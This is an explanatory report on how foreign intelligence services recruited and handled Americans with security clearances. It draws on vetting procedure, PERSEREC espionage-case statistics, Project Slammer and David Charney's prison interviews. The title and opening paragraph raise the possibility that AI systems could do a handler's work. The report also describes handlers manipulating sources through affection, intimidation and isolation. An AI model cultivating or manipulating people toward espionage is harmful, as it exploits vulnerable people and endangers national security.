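# How foreign intelligence services recruited people with security clearances, and what it implies about AI handlers

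## Clearances, vetting and what counts as recruitment

An insider spy is someone whom a government has trusted with its secrets and who passes them to a foreign power. In the United States, that trust takes the form of a security clearance, an official decision that a person may have classified information up to a stated level, such as Secret or Top Secret. Officials make this decision after vetting the person through a background investigation, interviews and record checks. Foreign intelligence services have spent decades trying to win over people with clearances, and the officer who does this work, the handler, may spend years on a single person. This history is now also relevant to AI systems, which can hold long personal conversations with a great many people at once. Someone could in principle use them to do a handler's work.

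In the 1980s the US intelligence agencies began Project Slammer, a study that interviewed and psychologically assessed convicted American spies. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990) found that its subjects "almost invariably" thought of espionage only after they had reached a position of trust. Thirty offenders had agreed to talk by the time of Fischer's *Espionage*, a later account for the Defense Department's security institute, which made the stronger claim that none of those studied had taken a sensitive job intending to spy. If that is right, even careful vetting at entry would have found no intention to spy.

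Some of the worst exceptions spied for Cuba. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes how Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, early in her graduate studies. Velazquez befriended a fellow student, Ana Montes, and recruited her in turn. In March 1985 the two travelled secretly to Cuba for training that included practice polygraph tests. Montes became the top Cuba specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency and reported to Havana for 17 years. A Cuban officer told Kendall Myers, a college teacher, to seek a job in Washington with classified access, and Myers ended up as a State Department analyst with a Top Secret clearance. In these cases there was something to find at entry, and vetting missed it. The FBI arrested Montes in 2001 and Myers in 2009, long after the interim report, so "almost invariably" describes the spies whom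 the United States had caught and interviewed by 1989, all of whom were men and most of whom were volunteers.

### From application to clearance

A clearance only makes a person eligible for access to classified information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). The holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and need the particular material for their work. The three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, reflect how much damage disclosure could do to national security. Some material is also kept in closed compartments, chiefly sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods. Compartmented material has stricter standards than other information at the same level, according to the primer's 2016 edition.

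Only an employer can start the clearance process. The candidate then fills in a long questionnaire about their homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and arrests. For decades this has been Standard Form 86, which a simpler form is now replacing. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) began using the new form in April 2026 for the updates that people file every five years, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that runs vetting reform.

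Investigators then compare the answers with criminal, credit and other records, and for the higher levels they also interview the candidate and people who know them. DCSA carries out about 95 percent of the government's background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. In the spring quarter of 2026, the average investigation took 57 days in the category that includes Secret and 82 days in the one that includes Top Secret. DCSA hopes to shorten these times further. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that the agency is trying to have AI make many small decisions within a case and pass the result to a human.

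Next an adjudicator, at most agencies one of the employer's own staff, weighs the file against the adjudicative guidelines. The directive that took effect in 2017 has thirteen of them:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
- sexual behavior, personal conduct and criminal conduct
- finances
- alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions
- handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology

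Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that ease it. If a candidate is steadily repaying a debt from a medical emergency, it counts against them less than a gambling debt would. A single fact usually doesn't decide a case, because the adjudicator has to judge the whole person, although nearly all the evidence is about that person's past.

Slammer's subjects went wrong in the years after entry. Investigators used to reopen each file at fixed intervals, traditionally every five years for Top Secret and every ten for Secret, and much could go unnoticed in between. Continuous vetting has replaced that routine. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) defines it as a combination of automated record checks, information from the employing agency, and inquiries triggered by a date or an event. DCSA had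 enrolled roughly four million clearance holders by December 2024, according to its director (GovExec, 2025). At the end of June 2026 it stopped offering the old reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. The new system also creates extra work, and in that same quarter the number of open cases with an alert that needed a follow-up investigation tripled, from 9,000 to 27,000.

### How many people hold clearances

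It is hard to say how many people hold US security clearances. The law requires a yearly count for Congress, but as of August 2022, the last government-wide count made public was the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI released it only because the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, filed a freedom-of-information request. The total was 4.2 million people eligible for access to classified information, of whom 2.9 million had access, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Security Clearance* (2021). About 1.3 million of the total were at the Top Secret level, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022).

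The latest official figure covers only the Defense Department, now styled the Department of War. By ClearanceJobs' reading of the department's chart, about 5.5 million people were eligible for access to classified information in early fiscal year 2026, and between 2.2 and 2.4 million had access. The chart excludes four large intelligence agencies but includes people who have left their jobs and remain eligible, which helps explain why the department's total is higher than the whole government's in 2019. The underlying data are also poor. In 2024, GAO checked 28 statistics on the size of the cleared population at seven agencies and found 14 inaccurate and another 10 incomplete.

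By any of these counts, the cleared population is in the millions, while Herbig's study found 209 known offenders between 1947 and 2015, some of whom never held a clearance. When spies are this rare, almost any screening test will flag far more innocent people than spies. Suppose that 50 people out of 4.2 million were spying, and that a test caught all of them but wrongly flagged one innocent person in a hundred. Investigators would have to pick out the 50 spies from about 42,000 innocent people who were also flagged.

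### Handlers, sources and go-betweens

A source is a person who passes secrets to a foreign service. A handler recruits or directs the source. The handler is traditionally a member of that service, as *A Guide to the Psychology of Espionage* (2014) notes, but a private person may also act on its behalf. Handlers tell sources what to look for, teach them how to communicate, sometimes pay them, and reassure them when they lose their nerve.

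Some cases also involve a go-between, who carries material or messages and often has no clearance. Of the 209 offenders in Herbig's study, 62 held no clearance when they began, and 21 of those relied on an accomplice who had access. Gwendolyn Myers, Kendall's wife, worked in a bookstore and a bank. She typed up the notes her husband brought home and handed papers to the Cubans by swapping shopping carts in a supermarket. A foreign service may therefore cultivate someone the government has not vetted.

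A volunteer approaches a foreign service first, perhaps by contacting an embassy. Someone else draws in a recruit, whether an intelligence officer, a friend or a relative. These types of recruiter can overlap, as with Montes, whose friend was already working for Cuba when the friend brought her in. The labels "volunteer" and "recruit" describe only how the spying began. A volunteer whom a service accepts usually gets a handler too, and may work under that handler's direction for years. We can therefore infer little from a high share of volunteers about how much handlers matter once the spying has started.

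### Five conditions for espionage

Herbig holds that every act of espionage needs five elements: opportunity, conception, motive, a lack of internal constraints and ineffective external constraints. Timm (1991), in *Who Will Spy?*, had set out nearly the same list but specified *perceived* opportunity, because a person has to believe that they can do it. Since all five are necessary, blocking any one of them would prevent espionage, but vetting addresses some of them much better than others.

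| Condition | What it means | What the first check covers | What later review can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Access to secrets and a way to pass them on | Nothing; the clearance itself helps create it | Access can end, though memory remains |
| Conception | The idea of spying as something one might do | Nothing, if the idea has not yet come | Very little; an idea leaves no record |
| Motive | A want that spying could satisfy | Debts, foreign ties, allegiance | New debts and other changes that reach a database |
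| Weak internal restraint | Too little conscience, loyalty or self-control to stop | Past honesty, crime, drinking, drug use | Arrests, reports from work |
| Weak external restraint | Little chance that anyone will notice or intervene | Nothing; this depends on the workplace | The monitoring is itself a restraint |

The first investigation mainly covers a candidate's motive and internal restraint as they stood on one date. *Psychology of Espionage* (2017), published in the CIA's journal, gives a shorter scheme for spies who act mainly out of self-interest. Its three elements are personality dysfunctions, a state of crisis and ease of opportunity. An investigator may see signs of the dysfunctions in a candidate's history, but the crisis may be ten years away.

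Continuous vetting narrows that gap when a crisis leaves a trace, such as a bankruptcy or an arrest. A new friendship leaves few traces, so officials depend largely on the clearance holder to report it. Herbig describes how Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at US Pacific Command, began an affair with a Chinese graduate student after they met at a conference in 2011. His clearance required him to disclose foreign contacts, but on the forms he gave a masculine version of her name.

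Conception deserves more attention than it usually gets, because another person can supply it. While a volunteer comes to the idea alone, a handler can suggest it to someone who had never considered it, offer a motive, and wear down that person's scruples. Conversation can therefore influence three of the five conditions, and all three are liable to change after the investigator has closed the file.

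### Where the evidence comes from

Much of this knowledge goes back to 1985, when the authorities arrested eleven Americans for espionage, among them John Walker, a Navy radioman who had sold secrets for two decades. The Defense Department set up a commission under General Richard Stilwell to examine its security practices, and the commission found that the rules for refusing clearances lacked a firm basis in research. It argued that if heavy drinking was a ground for refusal, someone should show that heavy drinkers were more likely to compromise secrets. The department founded PERSEREC, its personnel security research center, in 1986 to do such research. According to *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008), the center has kept a database of American espionage cases since 1987, drawn mostly from open sources such as press accounts and court papers. *Americans Who Spied Against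 Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) was the first full analysis, covering 117 cases.

The evidence is mostly American because the United States has published the most about its own spies. Besides people convicted of espionage, the center's database includes some who defected, died before trial or pleaded guilty to lesser charges, provided there was clear evidence against them. By 2015 it also included people who had leaked to the press or broken export-control laws, so not all of the 209 had a handler.

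A more serious limit is that it covers only people who were caught or exposed. Herbig says there are undoubtedly other cases that the government has kept quiet, and more that nobody has discovered. The missing cases probably differ from the known ones. Fischer reports that in the first 117 cases, the authorities stopped 44 percent of volunteers in the attempt, but only 7 percent of recruits. A spy who gets past the first contact may still be caught years later, so these figures do not measure how many escape altogether. But if recruits are that much harder to stop at the start, they are probably also harder to find later, and the public record would then underrepresent cases in which a handler did the work well.

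## What 209 American espionage cases show in numbers

PERSEREC's coders built the espionage database by reading published accounts and filling in a fixed set of variables for each spy. Wood and Wiskoff began with 56 variables covering the person's background and job, how the spying started and ended, and the apparent motive. The coders recorded details that could change, such as marital status, as they stood when the spying began. Several people coded the cases over the years, following a detailed codebook. They used agencies' classified files to fill some gaps, but kept classified material out of the database.

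The center published reports on the database in 1992, 2002, 2008 and 2017, each covering a somewhat different group of people. The 117 people in Wood and Wiskoff's report included spies from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. In *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, Herbig and Wiskoff (2002) moved the Second World War cases to a separate database and added newer cases, which brought the total to 150 people. Herbig's 2008 report covered 173 people and compared time periods, whereas the earlier reports had compared types of spy, such as military and civilian.

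The 2017 report covers 209 people and keeps that arrangement. Herbig sorts them into three cohorts by the year they began spying, rather than the year of their arrest, because she assumes that the circumstances of the time influenced their decision. The table below gives her main counts. Clearance status is unknown for nine people, and two more are missing from the figures on who made the first approach.

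| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |
| Held a clearance at the start | 51 | 50 | 37 | 138 |
| Held no clearance | 12 | 21 | 29 | 62 |
| Volunteers | 34 | 47 | 39 | 120 |
| Recruits of a foreign service | 26 | 15 | 16 | 57 |
| Recruits of a friend | 5 | 9 | 8 | 22 |
| Recruits of a relative | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Stopped before passing anything | 6 | 29 | 19 | 54 |
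| Spied for five years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 | 56 |
| Received no payment, where known | 19 of 54 | 41 of 68 | 34 of 50 | 94 of 172 |

Only 18 of the 209 spies were women. In the 1980s more than half of the new spies were under 30, and many were junior enlisted men. Since 1990 half have been 40 or older and three-quarters have been civilians. The share who were contractors roughly doubled, to 21 percent.

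The cohorts are small enough for single coding decisions to matter. Herbig dates the start of Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers's spying for Cuba to 1978 in her account of the couple but to 1980 in her list of cases, which moves them both from the first cohort to the second.

### Clearances and first approaches

Two-thirds of the 209 held a clearance when they began to spy. Of the 62 with no clearance, ten relied on what they remembered from earlier access, and two had put documents aside before they lost their clearances. In total, the government had cleared at least 150 of the 209, or 72 percent, at some point.

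The share of people without a clearance rose from 18 percent of the earliest cohort to 43 percent of the latest. Much of the change comes from the kinds of cases prosecutors now bring, so it does not by itself show that foreign services have turned from cleared people to outsiders. American espionage law does not always require the information to be classified. Of the 29 people in the latest cohort who had no clearance, Herbig lists 16 as having passed material that was either unclassified or only restricted from export. Some of them were informing on immigrant communities for Iraq or Syria, which requires no clearance.

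The latest cohort is also mixed in other ways. Seven of its 67 members leaked to the press, and another 15 are included only because they broke export-control laws or worked secretly for a foreign government. The two earlier cohorts, with 142 people in total, include no leakers and only eight people who fall outside what Herbig calls classic espionage, the passing of protected national security information to a foreign power. Any trend from the 1980s into the latest cohort may therefore partly reflect this change in membership.

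Of the 207 people for whom it is known how they began spying, 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the 87, friends recruited 22, and relatives recruited eight. Friends and relatives did about a fifth of the recruiting in the earliest cohort and about two-fifths in each later one. Of the spies in Wood and Wiskoff's data, 43 percent had partners or belonged to a group.

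People with clearances were somewhat more likely than people without them to have volunteered rather than been recruited. Matching Herbig's list of the 62 uncleared people against her appendix of cases gives 31 volunteers and 31 recruits. About three in five of the others volunteered.

Some of these labels are judgment calls. Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy submariner, counts as a recruit, apparently because a letter from "Vladimir" in Russia had invited him to help. The FBI had written the letter, so no foreign service recruited him. Benjamin Bishop counts as a volunteer, although his Chinese girlfriend asked him for help with her research and he used classified documents to answer her questions. Nobody charged the girlfriend, so it isn't clear that a foreign service recruited Bishop.

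The count of recruits also leaves out every failed recruitment attempt. The database counts someone who walks into an embassy to offer secrets as a volunteer, even if the FBI arrests them a week later. It omits anyone who turns down a foreign officer's approach, because they have committed no crime. We therefore can't use the figure of 57 to estimate how often foreign services tried to recruit Americans, or what share of their attempts succeeded.

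This selection affects the finding that recruits were much harder than volunteers to stop at the outset. In the first 117 cases, the authorities stopped only two of the 17 people recruited by friends or relatives at the outset, and one of the 26 recruited by a foreign service. A recruit already has a contact when the spying begins, whereas a volunteer has to find one, often in a place that the FBI is watching. Across the three cohorts of the 2017 report, 58 people began by contacting a foreign embassy. Recruits may therefore have avoided early capture partly because they skipped the riskiest step, however skilled their handlers were.

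Herbig and Wiskoff found that foreign services had recruited two-fifths of the spies who had foreign relatives, close foreign friends or business connections overseas, compared with 6 percent of those with no such ties. One plausible reason for the difference is that a relative or business contact gives an intelligence officer a natural way to meet a potential recruit.

### Motives, by person and by motive

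Herbig sorts motives into seven categories, which are finer than the money, ideology, compromise and ego of MICE, the Cold War summary of why people spy. Money, coercion and thrills need no explanation. The other four are:

- **Divided loyalties:** putting another country or cause ahead of the United States
- **Disgruntlement:** resentment, usually over treatment at work
- **Ingratiation:** trying to win the favor of a relative, a friend or a handler
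- **Recognition:** wanting others to notice and reward one's talents

The coders chose one main motive for each person and ranked any others below it. In the next table, the left-hand columns count each person once, by main motive, and the right-hand columns count each person under every motive recorded.

| Motive | Main, 1947–79 | Main, 1980–89 | Main, 1990–2015 | Any, 1947–79 | Any, 1980–89 | Any, 1990–2015 |
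|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 41 | 58 | 37 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 17 | 18 | 30 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 22 | 20 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Recognition | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 | 100 | 129 | 134 |

Money was the main motive for 44 percent of the earliest cohort, 63 percent of the 1980s cohort and 37 percent of the latest. In the latest cohort, divided loyalties were the main motive for just one fewer person than money was. As a share of all motives counted, money rose from 41 percent to 45 percent, then fell to 28 percent.

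The 28 percent figure is money's share of the 134 motives recorded for the latest cohort. Herbig's summary mistakenly gives it as the share of people who had money as a motive, which was 55 percent, or 37 of 67. Money still had a part in most cases, but it was the only recorded motive for just seven of the people who began after the 1980s, compared with 26 of those who began in that decade.

Ingratiation hardly changed as a main motive, but as a contributing motive it grew from six people to 22, and recognition grew from two to 18. Attention and praise can satisfy both motives, and they are a large part of what a handler offers. But much of the ingratiation had little to do with any foreign officer. Rosario Ames, for example, was helping her husband, and Nathaniel Nicholson was helping his imprisoned father. The coders also recorded more motives per person, with the average rising from 1.5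 in the earliest cohort to 2.0 in the latest. Recent spies may have had more mixed motives, or journalists and prosecutors may have published more about them.

None of the people who began spying in 1980 or later did so mainly because they were coerced. Herbig offers two reasons. After Eastern Europe opened, Communist governments could no longer threaten the relatives of people living in the West, and growing acceptance of homosexuality made exposure a weaker threat. These changes probably help explain why coercion has stayed rare, but they fit the timing poorly, because coercion had already disappeared as a main motive among people who began in the 1980s and the Berlin Wall did not fall until the end of that decade. We also can't conclude from these numbers that blackmail doesn't work, since a target who reported the threat would not be in the database.

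All these motive labels depend on published accounts, and Herbig calls the ranking of motives subjective. The best evidence comes from the time of the crime, but for some people the only evidence is what they said after arrest, when spies tend to describe their intentions favorably. A single label can also hide a change in motive. Nine of the longer-term spies in Wood and Wiskoff's report later took on a different motive, and in every case it was money.

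### Why percentages from earlier reports differ

Percentages in the 2008 report differ from these, even for the same decades, because the database had 36 more people in it by 2017. Some of them had started spying long before but had only recently been exposed, such as Marta Velazquez, whose indictment prosecutors unsealed in 2013. The newer cases also include a higher proportion of leaks, export offenses and secret work for foreign governments.

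Figures had shifted in the same way before. Herbig and Wiskoff reported that three-quarters of all spies whom the authorities stopped at their first attempt had made it in the 1980s. In the 2017 counts, that share is just over half (29 of 54). Herbig and Wiskoff also put the rate of volunteering in the 1990s at 70 percent, when they knew of only about 20 people who had spied since the Cold War ended. The rate is 59 percent for everyone who began between 1990 and 2015.

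Some percentages differ only because they have different bases, so quoting one without its base can mislead. Divided loyalties was the sole motive of nine people in the latest cohort, which is 13 percent of the cohort but 41 percent of the 22 members who had a single motive.

### Pay and length of spying

Most known spies earned little, and many earned nothing. Herbig reports that 68 percent of the latest cohort received no payment, or 34 of the 50 people for whom this is known. It is not known whether the other 17 were paid, so the true share could be higher or lower.

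People who were never paid may still have wanted money. Across all three cohorts, 94 people received nothing. The authorities stopped 46 of them before they could deliver anything, and another 24 acted out of ideology or loyalty to another country and did not ask for payment. In the latest cohort, money was the main motive for 25 people, but only 16 people in that cohort are known to have received any. Many of the others were presumably hoping to be paid.

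Only four of the 209 became millionaires by spying: Larry Wu-Tai Chin, John Walker, Clyde Conrad and Aldrich Ames. All four began before 1990. Wood and Wiskoff warn that reported sums are often the government's best guess, drawn largely from what it could prove in court.

The spying lasted less than a year for 38 people, between one and five years for 61, and five years or more for 56. The remaining 54 never passed anything. The share who spied for at least five years fell from 37 percent of the earliest cohort to 26 percent of the next and 18 percent of the one after, which Herbig calls "heartening" for counterespionage.

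The drop in the 1980s comes entirely from the wave of young, mostly inept volunteers whom the authorities caught immediately. Among people who passed any information, 40 percent of the earliest cohort and 42 percent of the 1980s cohort kept spying for five years or more.

The equivalent figure for the latest cohort is 25 percent, which is almost certainly too low because the data omit long-running spies who had not yet been caught, such as anyone who started in 2005 and was still undetected ten years later. Discovery can take far longer than ten years. The FBI arrested Ben-Ami Kadish, a former Army engineer, in 2008 for giving documents to Israel between 1979 and 1985.

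The number of known cases also depends on what the government chooses to prosecute. For much of the Cold War, officials often let detected spies go rather than risk exposing sources and methods at trial. The Carter administration decided in 1977 to prosecute aggressively, and Congress passed new laws on surveillance and on handling secrets in court. Herbig and Wiskoff think these changes partly caused the threefold rise in publicly known cases in the 1980s. The early cohort probably understates how many Americans were spying at the time, but we can't say by how much.

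Contact between spies and foreign services remained mostly in person. Of the 77 methods of handing over information that Herbig found for the latest cohort, 44 were meetings. Six people made their first contact over the internet according to her table, or eight according to her text. Her cases stop in 2015 and are a poor guide to handlers whom a source meets only online.

### Crises, triggers and the missing comparison group

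Herbig also counted the personal problems people had in the six months before they began to spy, and the triggers, meaning the events that seem to have finally prompted them to start. The same person can appear in several rows.

| What published accounts reported | People | Share of 209 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: immediate financial crisis | 16 | 8% |
| Trigger: conflict at work or with another person | 16 | 8% |
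| Trigger: separation or divorce | 5 | 2% |
| Trigger: threat to self or family | 2 | 1% |
| Trouble with debt | 68 | 33% |
| Greed, or a reported desire for money | 36 | 17% |
| Financial irresponsibility | 22 | 11% |
| Marital problems | 20 | 10% |
| Start of an extramarital affair | 20 | 10% |
| Separation or divorce | 19 | 9% |
| Move to a new place | 13 | 6% |
| New engagement or marriage | 11 | 5% |
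| New partner | 10 | 5% |
| Physical separation from a partner | 8 | 4% |
| Death of a relative or close friend | 7 | 3% |
| Radically different behavior | 7 | 3% |
| Diagnosis of a terminal illness | 5 | 2% |

Debt stands out, appearing in one case in three, though not all of these people necessarily spied because of it. Of 78 spies with a money motive, Wood and Wiskoff judged that 57 had acted from greed, 16 from debt and five from both.

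Clear triggers are much less common. The table lists 39, so for at least four in five spies the published record shows no clear trigger. Life crises were more frequent. Herbig and Wiskoff found that a quarter of their 150 spies had been through something like a divorce, a death or a failed love affair in the months before.

The coding could be wrong in either direction. Press accounts leave a lot out, so the real numbers may be higher. But an arrest also sends reporters and investigators looking for debts and marital trouble that they would never have noticed in the spy's colleagues.

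The reports do not compare the spies with cleared people who did not spy. Wood and Wiskoff made no statistical comparison even with the general public, and left that to future research. Without a comparison, it is impossible to know whether 33 percent is unusually high. If a third of all clearance holders also had trouble with debt, the problem would not help an investigator identify spies. If only 3 percent did, it would be about ten times as common among spies and well worth noticing, although nearly everyone who had it would still be innocent.

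Herbig and Wiskoff report that 80 percent of known spies had shown at least one behavior or condition that the adjudicative guidelines treat as a concern. But such problems are common among cleared people and espionage is very rare, so Herbig and Wiskoff conclude that these factors alone cannot predict it.

They are more confident about when people turn to spying. Like Project Slammer, they found that very few spies had sought access in order to spy, and they argue that agencies should put more of their effort into reassessing experienced staff. They don't claim that reassessment was good at finding spies at the time. At least six people in their database were vetted again and kept their clearances while already spying.

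## What convicted spies said in interviews

The espionage database was compiled from press reports and court papers, which give little idea of how spying felt to the person doing it. Researchers had to interview convicted spies in prison to find out.

### How Project Slammer worked

Project Slammer was an official attempt to interview convicted spies. An interagency committee on personnel security sponsored it, and the team came from several intelligence agencies. They did the work alongside full-time jobs, according to the Intelligence Community Staff's *Project Slammer* (1988), a memo about requests from the project's director. Reporters and independent researchers wanted to talk to the same prisoners, and the director worried that too many interviews, especially by amateurs, would damage his own. He hoped for some "subtle control" over access, though he accepted that prisoners could speak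 to anyone they chose. His worry made sense, because people who tell a story many times tend to settle on one version of it.

Wilder's *The Psychology of Espionage* (2017) dates the start of the project to 1983, but Charney and Irvin's article of the same title (2016) traces it to the Stilwell commission of 1985. The commission may only have given new backing to work already under way.

The team interviewed only prisoners who agreed to it. Each spent hours on psychological tests and in-depth discussion. The researchers also asked people who had known the prisoner about his private life and how he had come across while spying. Wilder says the number of prisoners eventually passed 40 but gives no exact figure. He also cites three later Slammer reports: a study of convicted spies' personalities and *Why People Spy*, both from 1992, and *Managing At Risk Employees*, from 1993. None seems to be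 public.

That leaves the interim report, a few pages that the team finished in December 1989 and described as work in progress. It describes what the typical subject believed but never gives the number of men who believed it, so a trait on its list could have been nearly universal or merely common.

### What the interim report found

The report by the Intelligence Community Staff begins with how the spy sees himself when he starts spying. He thinks that he is special, perhaps unique, and that he deserves better than he has. He doesn't consider himself a bad person, and he believes that other people often do much the same thing. He sees his spying as separate from his government job, where he believes he still makes a real contribution. He thinks security rules don't really apply to him, and security briefings mean nothing to him unless something in them relates to his own life.

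A person with these beliefs moves toward crime through what the team called "continually narrowing options," in which his choices seem to shrink until espionage looks reasonable. Meanwhile, he begins to work out how he would do it and finds that the safeguards are easy to get around. He concludes that the secrets can't matter much, or they would be better guarded, and he comes to think of the crime as victimless. The team noted that these steps reinforce each other and often happen at the same time. Planning is therefore part of how he talks himself into spying, rather than something he starts after he has decided.

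The first contact with a foreign service makes the spy anxious, although some of the men interviewed also found it thrilling. Once he has established a relationship with the service, the strain becomes much more bearable, and the spying continues or "even flourishes." This is the report's most important finding about handlers, but it doesn't show why the strain eases. The spy might be calmer because a handler is reassuring him, or only because he has spied several times without getting caught.

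Other evidence suggests that reassurance helps keep a source spying. Wilder writes that good handlers try to keep a source stable as well as collect secrets, so that he can spy for as long as possible. The relationship is often intense and emotional, at least for the source. Robert Hanssen, who worked in counterintelligence at the FBI, spied for Moscow for a total of nine years between 1979 and 2001 and never let his handlers know who he was. In his letters he lectured them about the United States, but he also complained of loneliness and pleaded with them to answer. "I hate silence," he wrote. These letters are better evidence than a prison interview because he wrote them while he was still spying, although he wanted something from his readers. They suggest that a source can come to depend on a handler he knows largely through written messages.

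A handler can also create the fear that he then relieves. Sharon Scranage, a CIA secretary posted to Africa in 1983, met her future handler two days after she arrived, and he soon drew her into an affair. According to Wilder, he used both affection and intimidation, cut her off from her colleagues and attacked her trust in her boss. He made her more afraid of being discovered while presenting himself as her protector. Scranage later described herself as "a puppet" in his hands. The interim report describes no similar case, possibly because its subjects were all men and most had volunteered.

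Volunteers have already talked themselves into spying before they meet a handler, so the report can show that a handler's comfort keeps a source going, but not how often handlers also supply the arguments for starting.

Spying lost its glamour over the years. Some of Slammer's subjects had thought about offering to work for the United States against their handlers, usually after losing their access to secrets or when they felt a need to prove themselves. The team thought these men were negotiating rather than confessing. Others were worn out, and some of them broke contact or wanted to confess, but nobody in either group wanted to be punished. They felt remorse only after arrest, over their own stress and the pain they had caused their families, and hardly at all over the damage to national security.

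Many of the men told someone close to them about the spying, and some drew that person into it, so the team recommended that any investigation seek information from former spouses, lovers and close friends. Colleagues were less of a danger, since a false explanation usually satisfied anyone who asked about unexplained money or foreign trips.

### David Charney and the sense of failure

Slammer's team saw dozens of prisoners, while David Charney, a Virginia psychiatrist who had treated intelligence employees for years, saw only three but spent far longer with them. Defense lawyers brought him in to help with the cases of Hanssen; Earl Pitts, also of the FBI; and Brian Regan, an Air Force sergeant. Charney (2010), in *True Psychology of the Insider Spy*, says he could visit each man for up to two hours a week over a year, or roughly a hundred hours apiece. He also studied published accounts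 of most other American cases.

Charney traces the decision to spy to "an intolerable sense of personal failure, as privately defined by that person." Because the failure is privately defined, a man can feel it while everyone around him thinks he is doing well. Jim Nicholson, a senior CIA officer, had a good career and a comfortable middle-class life. But according to Wilder, he was deeply humiliated that he had no savings and couldn't give his children a richer life, and in 1994 he volunteered to spy for the Russians.

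A failure that only the person himself can define is very hard for anyone else to check, and after an arrest one could find something like it in almost any life. It is also far too common to explain espionage alone, as Charney accepts. *CIA, FBI Traitors Should Be Lured Back*, Stein's 2019 Newsweek article, reports a lecture in which Charney said that other men who feel they have failed drink, become depressed or have affairs. A few blame the people at work and set out to get back at them. Charney told CBS News that a "perfect storm" of badly timed events explains why these few do so. That is plausible, but it comes close to attributing the difference to luck.

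*The Ten Life Stages of the Insider Spy*, a page on the NOIR website where Charney promotes his ideas, divides a spy's life into stages. In the first three, early experiences make him sensitive to failure, stress builds up, and he resolves a crisis by deciding to spy. The next four cover recruitment and its aftermath, the remorse that soon follows, his active career as a spy, and any dormant periods. The last three run from just before his arrest to his brooding in jail.

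At first, the decision to spy seems to have rescued him. He has money, revenge and a foreign intelligence service that is delighted to have him. When the euphoria fades, he sees that he has failed again, and this time he can't resign, because his handler could expose him. Charney and Irvin describe him by then as lonely, trapped and dependent on his handler.

Much of this matches Slammer's findings about fading glamour and the wish to get out. The agreement is some evidence for both accounts, because the FBI arrested all three of Charney's men after 1989, so none of them can have been subjects of the interim report. But Charney knew that report and may have listened for the same themes. He also has less first-hand evidence about handlers than it seems. Regan had only tried to sell documents, so Charney's account of years of dependence must rest on Hanssen, Pitts and published cases. Jeffrey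 Carney, an Air Force linguist who spied for East Germany, has written that the account of the stages "actually made me tremble" with recognition. His testimonial appears on Charney's own website, but he had lived through what Charney describes.

### How far to believe the prisoners

Convicted spies have reason to present themselves well. In a letter from prison, Nicholson insisted that greed had never motivated him and that he had acted for his children. From the same prison, he later sent his youngest son to collect more than $47,000 from Russian officials and called the money a "pension." Hanssen, who had spied for the Soviet Union, claimed after his arrest that he had played a small part in bringing it down.

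Even a convicted spy who wants to be truthful may not know why he spied. William Kampiles, a junior CIA employee who sold the Soviets a secret satellite manual for $3,000 in 1978, thought bitterness about his job might have been part of his motive, but said that, looking back, "it's not really all that clear." Someone like Kampiles will probably give a reason if an interviewer presses him for one, but he may have only just thought of it.

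The interviewer's position also matters. Slammer's team worked for the government that had imprisoned these men. Charney worked for their defense, and he believes they were more open with him as a result. He may well be right, but they had just as much reason to give a sympathetic listener an account that made them look better, such as one that explained their spying by private failure rather than greed.

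The samples have further problems. Slammer could study only spies who had been caught and were willing to talk. Charney says about 95 percent of all spies are men. Forty people are enough to show that a pattern exists, but not how common it is among spies in general. Like the database, the published findings have no comparison group. Charney could compare spies informally with the many intelligence employees he had treated, but he doesn't present this as a systematic comparison.

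I trust the interviews most when a spy admits something unflattering, such as his fear at first contact or his lack of concern for the country, and least when he explains why he started spying.

### Three models built on such material

Psychologists have used interviews and case files to model how people become spies. Terry Thompson, a CIA research psychologist, separates the personal crisis that builds up from the trigger that leads the person to act, and Herbig's counts follow the same division. Charney and Irvin also summarize Thompson's account of what makes a crisis likely. In that account, a willingness to take risks may attract people to intelligence work and lead them into bad financial decisions. Others expect too much of the job, overrate their own talent and turn against a large, impersonal bureaucracy.

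Wilder points to personality and opportunity as well as the crisis. Wilder worries most about psychopathic, narcissistic and immature personalities, and some spies, including Hanssen, show a mixture. A crisis then makes the person think only about escaping the present problem and lose sight of lasting consequences. Opportunity means having access to secrets and a customer who seems generous and safe.

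A handler can exploit every part of this model. Narcissists crave admiration, and dependent people will do almost anything to keep a relationship going. A recruiter can also worsen a crisis, such as by increasing someone's debts, and make espionage seem safer than it is. Wilder thinks people often underestimate how much such manipulation contributes to the decision to spy.

In 2015 Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, looked for a pattern common to spying, sabotage and attacks on fellow employees. CREST's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* lists the parts of this pattern, called the critical path: personal predispositions, stressors, concerning behaviors, a poor response by the organization, and a "crime script" (the practical steps of the act).

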